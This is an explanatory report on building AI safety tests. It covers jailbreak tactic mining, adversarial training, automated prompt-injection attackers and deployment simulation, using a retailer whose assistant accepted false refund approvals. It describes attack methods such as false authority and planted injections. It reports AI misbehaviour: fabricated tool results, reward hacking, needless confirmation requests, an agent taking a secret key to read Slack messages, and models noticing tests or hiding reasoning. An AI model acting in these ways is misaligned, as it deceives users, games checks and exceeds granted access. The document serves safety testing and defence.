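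The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request in each prompt from the wording around it, matched that wording to known tactics, and wrote a definition for any tactic that seemed new. It found 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers grouped similar definitions, which left 5,688 distinct tactics, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the harm as a joke. The total is large partly because the sample is large. The same method found 510 tactics in 666 jailbreak templates from an existing collection.

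WildTeaming then draws a few tactics from the pool and has a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. One filter discards rewrites that have drifted from the original request, and another discards those that have become harmless. Real users tried the individual tactics, but many of the combinations will be new.

The researchers wanted many different attacks for each request, so they needed a measure that would not reward finding the same one repeatedly. Let ASR@*i* be the share of harmful requests for which a method finds at least *i* distinct successful attacks in 30 tries. Their score is the average over the first five:

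(ASR@1 + ASR@2 + ASR@3 + ASR@4 + ASR@5) / 5.

A method that always finds one attack and never a second gets a diversity score of 20 per cent. AutoDAN, an older automated method, scored almost exactly that on several models, although its ordinary attack success rate was around 90 per cent. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming and a rival method, PAIR, were about equally good at finding one attack (79.9 and 78.6 per cent), but WildTeaming scored 60.1 per cent on diversity and PAIR scored 44.9. WildTeaming found up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as competing methods. The diversity score is more useful for building a test suite, because a second copy of a known attack adds little.

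A suite also needs harmless cases that resemble attacks. The retailer's could include a receipt on which a real supervisor has written "approved", attached to a valid order. WildTeaming introduces a training set, WildJailbreak, with about 262,000 examples, including 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. A model trained on the harmful examples alone refused 54.4 per cent of the harmless lookalikes in a separate test. Adding harmless examples to the training cut that to 1.6 per cent, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.2 to 1.7 per cent. A developer who tested only on attacks would have preferred the first model and missed how often it refused harmless prompts.

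### Dividing the variants

Suppose the retailer's testers now have 200 working variants and as many honest documents. They divide them among three sets.

| Set | What goes into it | How the retailer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | False approvals on receipts and warranty forms, with honest documents of the same type | To train the classifier or model |
| Regression | The cleaned original and a few variants that once worked, with honest documents | On every release; engineers may read each failure |
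| Held-out | False approvals in delivery notes and letters, and some unrelated tactics, with honest documents | Shortly before release; the people building the fix do not see it |

Regression tests can resemble the training examples because they check only for known failures. The held-out set must differ substantially from those examples, because it estimates how well the fix will work against attacks that nobody used to build it. Setting aside a random 40 of the 200 variants would not provide enough difference, since all 200 come from the same finding. A classifier that has learned to look for the word "supervisor" might block all 40 and still miss a letter from the "returns department".

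WildJailbreak's results show how large this effect can be. When the researchers' model had no safety training, 71.0 per cent of attacks in the held-out part of WildJailbreak succeeded against it, as did 66.0 per cent of those in a separate collection of human-written jailbreak templates. Training on WildJailbreak cut these rates to 1.7 and 14.0 per cent. The two test sets had started at about the same difficulty, but after training, the attacks from the separate collection succeeded about eight times as often as the held-out ones. Only the 14.0 per cent figure is much use for judging how the model would hold up against attackers who have not read WildJailbreak.

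Variants of one attack also give less statistical evidence than the same number of independent attacks. If the repaired assistant blocks 40 independent attacks out of 40, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that the assistant's true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7 per cent. If the 40 are instead ten variants of each of four tactics, and variants of the same tactic nearly always succeed or fail together, the retailer has closer to four tests than 40. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 per cent.

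One remedy is to train on all but one family of attacks, test on the family left out, and repeat for each family in turn. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this for a detector of attempts to extract a system prompt. On average, the detector caught 99.98 per cent of attacks from the omitted family and flagged no harmless prompts. So a fix can work against methods it was not trained on, although it probably helped that there were only four families, all with the same goal. The retailer should expect weaker results when it trains on false approvals and tests on, say, documents written to change a delivery address.

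Results should also stay separate for each tactic, because an attacker needs only one that works and an average can hide it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned 30 published attacks into tests that run the same way on every model. Against GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5 per cent, but six attacks never worked and one worked 94 per cent of the time. Against the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average was only 9.1 per cent, yet one attack succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts.

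### Repeating the cycle with ReSI

Doing all this by hand for every finding and every new model would take a lot of people. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. It attacks a model, trains the model on the attacks that worked, checks the result, and attacks the new model. It starts from the requests in WildJailbreak's training set, so tactics that people tried on chatbots a few years ago indirectly shape its attacks, but it does not read live traffic.

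Each round has three stages:

1. Three automated attack methods rewrite the harmful requests and send them to the current model. A judge model scores the answers from 1 to 5, and ReSI keeps only attacks that score 5, after removing exact duplicates.
2. Small trials pair each source of attacks with each available training method, using 512 successful attacks per source. The best two pairings go forward.
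3. ReSI trains the model at full scale, revises the recipe if necessary, and accepts the safest version that passes a gate. If no version passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

To pass the gate, a model must have a lower attack success rate on 128 held-out requests. Neither the share of harmless requests it answers in full nor its instruction-following score may drop by more than three percentage points. ReSI compares the attack success rate with that of the previous round's model, but compares the other two measures with the original model's. If it compared those with the previous round's too, a model could lose three points in each of three rounds and end up nine points worse.

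In one recorded run, training the Qwen model on a larger set of attacks lowered its instruction-following score to 92 per cent, compared with 98 for the original, and the gate rejected the new version. ReSI then trained the rejected version with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This raised the score to 96 per cent and cut the success rate of a set of difficult attacks called H-CoT from 26 to 4 per cent, and ReSI accepted the result.

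Zheng and colleagues tested four models before and after ReSI. X-Teaming, in the third column, is an automated attacker that adapts over several conversation turns. ReSI did not use it for training or for choosing between versions.

| Model | Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) | Attack success with X-Teaming (%) | Harmless requests answered in full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05 → 0.45 | 80.50 → 16.98 | 96.0 → 98.8 |
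| Ministral-3-14B | 85.15 → 2.60 | 100.00 → 27.67 | 96.0 → 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.15 → 0.70 | 98.74 → 37.74 | 96.4 → 98.4 |
| Safin-1 | 2.10 → 0.35 | 64.78 → 43.40 | 88.4 → 85.6 |

The average for X-Teaming fell from 86.01 to 31.45 per cent, well below the 56.69 per cent of GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four leading models tested for comparison. This is good evidence that training on some attacks can protect against others. But the average after training was still far higher than on WildJailbreak, where it was about 1 per cent. Familiarity doesn't explain all of that gap, because X-Teaming was the harder test from the start. Still, a developer who looked only at WildJailbreak would think the problem was nearly solved.

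Other results need more caution. ReSI sometimes used H-CoT to choose between versions, and its gate shared some harmless requests and instruction-following prompts with the final evaluation, so Zheng and colleagues do not count those results as independent evidence. They also ran each comparison only once. The gate's samples are small. It counts one fewer successful attack out of 128 as an improvement, and it allows one extra refusal across 50 harmless requests but not two. Ministral also lost about five points on a test of scientific reasoning, an ability the gate did not measure.

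To use ReSI on incidents, the retailer would add its false approvals to the pool of starting requests. The design allows this, but the experiments do not test whether a few real findings would make a noticeable difference among thousands of generated attacks.

### Attacks found before anyone uses them

OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser starts from internal testing, not from observed abuse. The company's own automated attacker wrote the resignation email.

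The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for injections that worked. Before settling on an injection, it can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the browser agent would produce in response. The attacker then revises and retests the draft several times. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over people outside the company because they cannot see the agent's reasoning. The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

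OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against this attacker, prioritizing the attacks that still succeeded, and released one version to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context, and other protections outside the model. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers cannot tell how much it helped.

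*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside several defending models. Training rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. The attacker could usually change only a single tool result or a few ordinary files, and automated checks rejected attacks that broke these limits. The retailer's tests need the same kind of restriction. A tester may alter a receipt but not the order database, because a customer could not alter the database.

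OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test the result, the researchers ranked one set of attacks by how often each had worked, trained on the weaker half and held out the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out one whole dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and everything related to agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of these held-out attacks, depending on the set. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which a user types into the chat. The held-out figures are for injections hidden in other content, many of them chosen for their strength, and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, and the held-out one is the better guide to how the model would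 handle a new attack on an agent.

An internal attacker can produce thousands of variants and find a weakness before it hurts a customer, but it searches only where its developers point it. If the retailer had built one without thinking of uploaded receipts, the attacker could have run for months without finding the false approvals. Now that the eleven refunds have shown that receipts matter, the retailer can add them to the places where its attacker may write and let it look for tricks that no customer has tried yet.

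Live findings alone would not be enough either. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of attacks from people, prompted models and production are too small, so a model trained on them quickly learns their particular patterns and remains open to attackers who adapt. Live findings also include only attacks that somebody noticed. But they show how often people use a trick and how much it costs, which internal red-teaming cannot. The retailer can combine the two by searching its old logs for every trick that its own testers discover. Any match is an incident, because someone has already used the trick on the live system.

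Tactics also carry over between businesses. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The false approval in the retailer's case used the same tactic, and a tester who had filed that tactic under "false authority" might have tried it on receipts.

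According to a summary by daily.dev, Google catalogues attacks on Gemini in its Workspace products from its own red-teaming, from outsiders it pays to report them, and from public sources. It then reportedly expands new attacks into synthetic training data, retrains its classifiers, and checks the defences in simulations of the whole system.

Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but does not change the underlying dynamic. He wants clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. For the retailer, a rule in code that blocks refunds without a matching order is such a limit, and the retailer's tests can check that the rule still works. A browser agent that has to read any page and act on any site is much harder to limit, so its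 developer depends more on training and testing.

### Retiring and refreshing tests

A test suite that only grows will eventually slow every release. If the retailer adds five findings a month with 40 variants each, it will have 2,400 tests after a year, and running each one 20 times will take 48,000 conversations per release. The retailer could run the original and two or three varied examples of each tactic before each release, and the rest once a month or after a change of model.

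A test that the system always passes may still be worth keeping as a regression test, because it can show when an old failure returns. But it no longer measures progress, since it cannot distinguish a good release from a better one. *WildTeaming at Scale* reported in 2024 that many safety benchmarks were either saturated in this way or contaminated, which usually means that the test questions were in the training data. By 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

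Scenarios often remain useful for testing after the original attacks stop working. A 2025 competition had people attack agents in a fixed set of situations. When OpenAI reran the human attacks on GPT-5.6, the only recorded success was a grading error, but new attacks from GPT-Red still worked on a little under 4 per cent of attempts. Against the older GPT-5.1, in a replica of the competition, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human competitors. The retailer should likewise keep the scenario of a customer with a false receipt, and have testers or an automated attacker write new receipts against each major release.

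New attacks can succeed far more often than old ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B with fixed jailbreak templates, which succeeded 12.2 per cent of the time. An attacker trained against that model succeeded 94 per cent of the time. After either of two kinds of defensive training, a newly trained attacker succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. Testing with the fixed templates alone would not have shown how much the original model needed that training. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the defences of Google's Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases.

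Each time engineers see a held-out failure and adjust the fix, the held-out set becomes a weaker measure of how the system handles unfamiliar attacks. ReSI's use of H-CoT to pick winners is an example. The simplest rule is that once engineers have read a held-out failure, they move it to the regression set and replace it with a test they have not seen. The retailer should also delete or rewrite tests that no longer match its rules or products, such as any that assume an old return period.

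### Effort for attacks nobody has seen

Incidents tend to use up all the testers' time because they involve an angry customer and a known loss. A developer who wants to find unknown attacks has to set aside some hours that can't be spent on incidents. The number of hours is a matter of judgement, but the developer's own results can help in choosing it.

Suppose the retailer's testers spend a month looking freely for weaknesses and find 60 successful attacks, which they sort by tactic. Six of the tactics appear only once. I. J. Good's 1953 method, which built on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next successful attack will use a new tactic by dividing the number of tactics seen once by the total number of successful attacks. Here that is 6/60, or 10 per cent. If the figure is high, more searching will probably reveal new tactics. If it drops to 1 per cent, the same testers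 using the same methods are unlikely to find many more, and the retailer should bring in different people or tools.

The estimate assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the last 60. Criminals have different skills and motives from the testers, so an estimate of 1 per cent would not mean that the retailer is nearly safe. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide the tactics.

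Automated attackers can also keep using similar attacks. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths pushed it to look for each one's weakness. In a related trial with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. The retailer could use several defenders on a small scale by running its attacker against older versions of the assistant and against assistants built on other suppliers' models, then trying the attacks it finds on the current version.

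Human testers are still useful here, even though GPT-Red beat them in the 2025 scenarios, which somebody else had chosen. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red never considers, and that it has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. The retailer could therefore leave the known receipt tricks to the automated attacker and have its human testers work on whatever is newest, such as a tool added to the assistant last week that customers haven't yet had time to abuse.

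## Can past traffic predict how the next release will behave?

Suppose the retailer wants to move its assistant to a newer model. Its regression tests will show whether the new model still accepts false approvals, and its automated attacker will look for other tricks. Both use inputs chosen for being difficult, so they don't measure how often the new model will go wrong in an ordinary week. To estimate that, the retailer can rerun its old conversations from ordinary weeks with the new model and count the failures.

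Using past traffic to predict how the next release will behave is called *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it at OpenAI on past ChatGPT conversations.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the *prefix*) and deletes the rest.
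2. **Regenerate.** The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. **Audit.** An automated auditor searches the new responses for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast.** The developer adds any new failures to its list and freezes the instructions that a grading model uses to recognise each kind. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
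5. **Check.** After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

The method uses the new model's failure rate when it continues prefixes from the old model's conversations, *r*(new → old), to forecast its failure rate after release, *r*(new). If the retailer replays 50,000 conversations and the new model tries to issue 20 refunds without an order lookup, the forecast is 40 such attempts per 100,000 conversations.

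The graders have to stay frozen because the retailer could not otherwise tell a change in the model from a change in the grading. But using the same grader for both the forecast and the outcome hides its mistakes. If it wrongly flags 10 harmless responses in every 100,000, it adds 10 to both, and the forecast still looks accurate. The last step therefore checks how well the simulation predicts the number of failures the grader flags, which may differ from the true number.

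Each simulation covers a single response. The earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model, so a failure that builds up over several of the new model's own replies may not appear. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information automatically and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. The retailer's false approvals all involved uploaded receipts, so a simulation with the same exclusions would have missed them.

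The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of *misalignment*, in which a model acts against what its developers or users intend, for instance by making up results from a tool it never used.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each failure will be as common in the new release as in the previous one. The other uses *Challenging Prompts*, a set of real prompts OpenAI collected because they had caused earlier models to fail. OpenAI reports results on this set in its system cards, the safety testing documents it publishes with each model. The prompts are useful for comparing models on hard cases, but OpenAI states in the GPT-5.4 system card that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To forecast failure rates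 from these results, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating earlier models' scores to their failure rates in use, but they had data from only three models, which is very few for fitting a line.

A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Among categories that had Challenging Prompts and whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of those five concerned extremism, where the prompts caused no failures in any of the models and so gave no prediction, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 against 7 out of 10. With smaller changes included, the score is 20 against 16 out of 27.

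The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of GPT-5.2.

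### The preregistered comparison

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and scoring rule before GPT-5.4 came out. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change, but it did not.

They scored each forecast *p* with the negative log-likelihood,

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)),

where *K* is the number of failures among *N* sampled responses after release. The score is low when the forecast made the observed count likely. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test gave a *p*-value of 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage. A second test, against Challenging Prompts, favoured the simulation in 6 of 9 categories with a *p*-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts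 after seeing the outcomes.

The table gives some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
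| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very good. The rate roughly tripled, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. But the average depends heavily on common failures, because the same proportional error is penalized more when *K* is large. Fabricated facts worsened the simulation's average more than any other category, although its forecast there was off by a factor of only 2.5. Without that category, the simulation's average would have been better than that of the no-change forecast.

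Williams and colleagues explain the result partly by noting that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. By proportional error, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. These figures fairly describe where the simulation helps, but the comparison favors it because a category enters the first group only if the no-change forecast was wrong by at least 1.5-fold. Nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into.

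OpenAI's announcement calls the forecasts "preregistered", but Williams and colleagues use the more precise term "outcome-blinded". They made their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. Afterwards, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also disclose that they miscopied one GPT-5.2 rate as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation. The main comparison was not statistically significant in the original, revised or corrected version.

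### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

*Calculator hacking* first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period. Their automated audit found the behaviour in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so the audit would have caught it before release.

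That is the best evidence for the third step, but it is a single case of a fairly common failure, found in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers had calculated that auditing 700,000 conversations would probably detect any new type of failure that occurred in at least 0.003 per cent of responses. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses a type of failure that appears ten times, and one success is not enough to establish that.

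Calculator hacking also produced the method's largest forecasting error. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. Instead, the graders found that it rose to 35.2 in actual use, about 21 times the forecast. For a service with a million responses a day, a developer expecting 17 cases a day would have had 352.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues split the error in two. After release, they had real GPT-5.4 conversations, so they could also replay those with GPT-5.4 itself. The ratio of forecast to outcome is then the product of two ratios:

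*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first ratio on the right compares the same model on old and new prefixes, so it measures drift in the traffic. The second compares simulated and real use of GPT-5.4, so it measures how far the simulated environment differs from the live one. The two errors can offset each other. If drift doubles the forecast and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

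The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their simulation pipeline and the one serving real users, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its own pipeline but cannot stop its customers from changing. However, the published results include no new forecast showing that the fix worked.

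A developer can check for this problem before release by simulating the model it already has. If the retailer replays last month's conversations with last month's model, the failure rate should match the one in its logs. A large difference means the simulated environment is wrong, and the retailer should fix it before trusting any forecast about the new model.

The traffic part of the error depends on which conversations the developer samples. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period, which covers more situations and seasonal changes. They later concluded that the most recent weeks might have worked better, because in a typical category the failure rate varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt during those periods may explain some of the variation. They also warn that their results come from a series of similar models.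 If the retailer's new assistant could telephone customers, for instance, no old conversation would show how customers use that ability.

### When the model uses tools

An agent is harder to simulate. The retailer cannot let an untested model issue real refunds, because the test would then cause the harm it is meant to forecast. The retailer also cannot simply replay the old tool results, since the new model may call different tools or send them different requests.

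Williams and colleagues studied this problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 sessions by the company's own staff. Another language model acted as a simulator, writing the results that the tools would have returned. The researchers gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new model made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result. It could also use the copy to run any command that needed only the code.

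The researchers measured realism by having a judge model pick the real continuation of a session from a pair, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all four, where 50 per cent would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds with this kind of judge, so a different judge might spot the simulated one more often. They also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found failure rates close to those in real use.

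OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, although it was flagged less often overall.

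The simulation shows a smaller improvement than OpenAI's purpose-built tests. In one of those tests, which used very difficult hacking tasks, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of attempts and Astra never did. In the simulation of ordinary work, Astra still produced almost half as many severe flags as Sol. OpenAI presents the simulation as an extra signal about use inside the company, since outside customers give its models different work. The simulation's figures also compare two simulated runs, so they do not test a forecast against later use.

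*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler simulation that Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses to screen its customer-service agents before live tests. A batch of 100 simulated sessions takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. Tools that would change anything return invented results in the correct format, so the simulation cannot test the bank's own back-end systems, delays, or the effects of an action. For the same reason, the retailer's simulation could show that the new model calls the refund tool without looking up the order, but not whether the payment system would have stopped the refund.

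### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would with a real customer. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. It could make the model look safer than it is, if the model behaves well only because it expects a grade, or less safe, if it takes risks because it thinks nothing is real.

Tests built from old conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than tests built from invented ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of records from each kind of conventional test as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly from people trying out the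 model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model explicitly stated that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. A broader measure, *metagaming*, counts any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of the test samples and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

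The results for agents are less reassuring. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of sessions and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76 per cent, but those sessions came from a mix of models, so some of the difference may be due to the models rather than the simulation. The judge, this time Sol, took Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6 per cent of the time, a measure OpenAI considers more informative. OpenAI also reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in the simulation and in real use.

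When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. This result is not conclusive, because models don't always write down what they notice. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If Astra doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't notice one than it would be for earlier models. The same problem affects the grading of any failure that depends on the model's intent.

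OpenAI says in a later post, *How we measure alignment*, that models can recognise simulations, as they can conventional tests, because simulated tool results can be inconsistent. Real sessions can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* pointed to tool errors and to files edited since the model last read them. Removing every such oddity would make the simulation less realistic, and Williams and colleagues find that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

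OpenAI also found that models with high rates of metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So a developer cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that models will always behave worse in real use. It has to compare the simulation with real use after each release.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

OpenAI built the models and graders in these experiments and holds the private logs. No independent group appears to have repeated the forecasting test. Nubank also finds simulation useful, but its work does not test whether forecast rates match the rates seen after release.

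Public conversations can be used in place of private logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that several of the detector studies used. Volunteers shared these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

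The average hides large differences between kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar test with five OpenAI models. WildChat prompts produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although none of the original conversations could have contained it. But for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as false claims of finished work, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Around two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to study an ordinary chatbot, but would learn little from it about an agent that works for an hour with a dozen tools.

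Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it most affected judgments of whether a model had concealed its uncertainty, making errors about three times as large. This makes sense because the grader has to know what the model was unsure of.

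Public conversations also let an auditor put the same prompts to different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll did so with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates its own scenarios. The two sets of scores ranked these models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A model's ordinary behaviour may therefore predict its behaviour in serious situations. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common minor faults drive both rankings. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching to another OpenAI judge hardly changed the order, but this does not rule out that bias.

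Checking whether WildChat predicts real use still requires private data. OpenAI has run this check for its own models, and WildChat may suit them particularly well because it came from earlier versions of ChatGPT. Other companies would have to do the same before an auditor could know how far to trust results from WildChat for their models.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of a million contains at least one case is

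1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent. Nine times out of ten, the simulation would find nothing. Yet a service with a million conversations a day would have such a failure every ten days on average.

A sample with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound after *n* independent trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the same formula that gave about 7 per cent for the retailer's 40 blocked attacks. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

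A million conversations without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million. In the example, that is 30 times the true rate and would still allow three failures a day. Sheahan and Carroll's 100,000 WildChat conversations give a bound of 3 in 100,000. A developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the one-in-10-million failure at least once.

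The rule assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound also applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample. A million ordinary chats without a failure do not limit how high the failure rate could be when the assistant receives a new type of document.

Measuring a rate takes more data than detecting a failure. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of a million messages would contain about five cases. A count of five is compatible with a true rate from 1.6 to 11.7 per million, so the developer could easily miss a doubling from one release to the next.

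Sampling can be more efficient if the developer knows where failures are more likely. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the traffic into groups, samples more heavily from the risky ones, and then weights each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic. Suppose 1 per cent of the retailer's conversations involve an uploaded document and a refund, and the new model fails in one in 10,000 of those. These failures would occur in one in a million conversations overall, so a uniform sample of 100,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average. If the retailer drew all 100,000 from the risky group, it would find about ten, and could multiply the observed rate by 0.01 to estimate their rate across all traffic. But it would learn nothing about failures in the other 99 per cent, so it should keep part of the sample for them.

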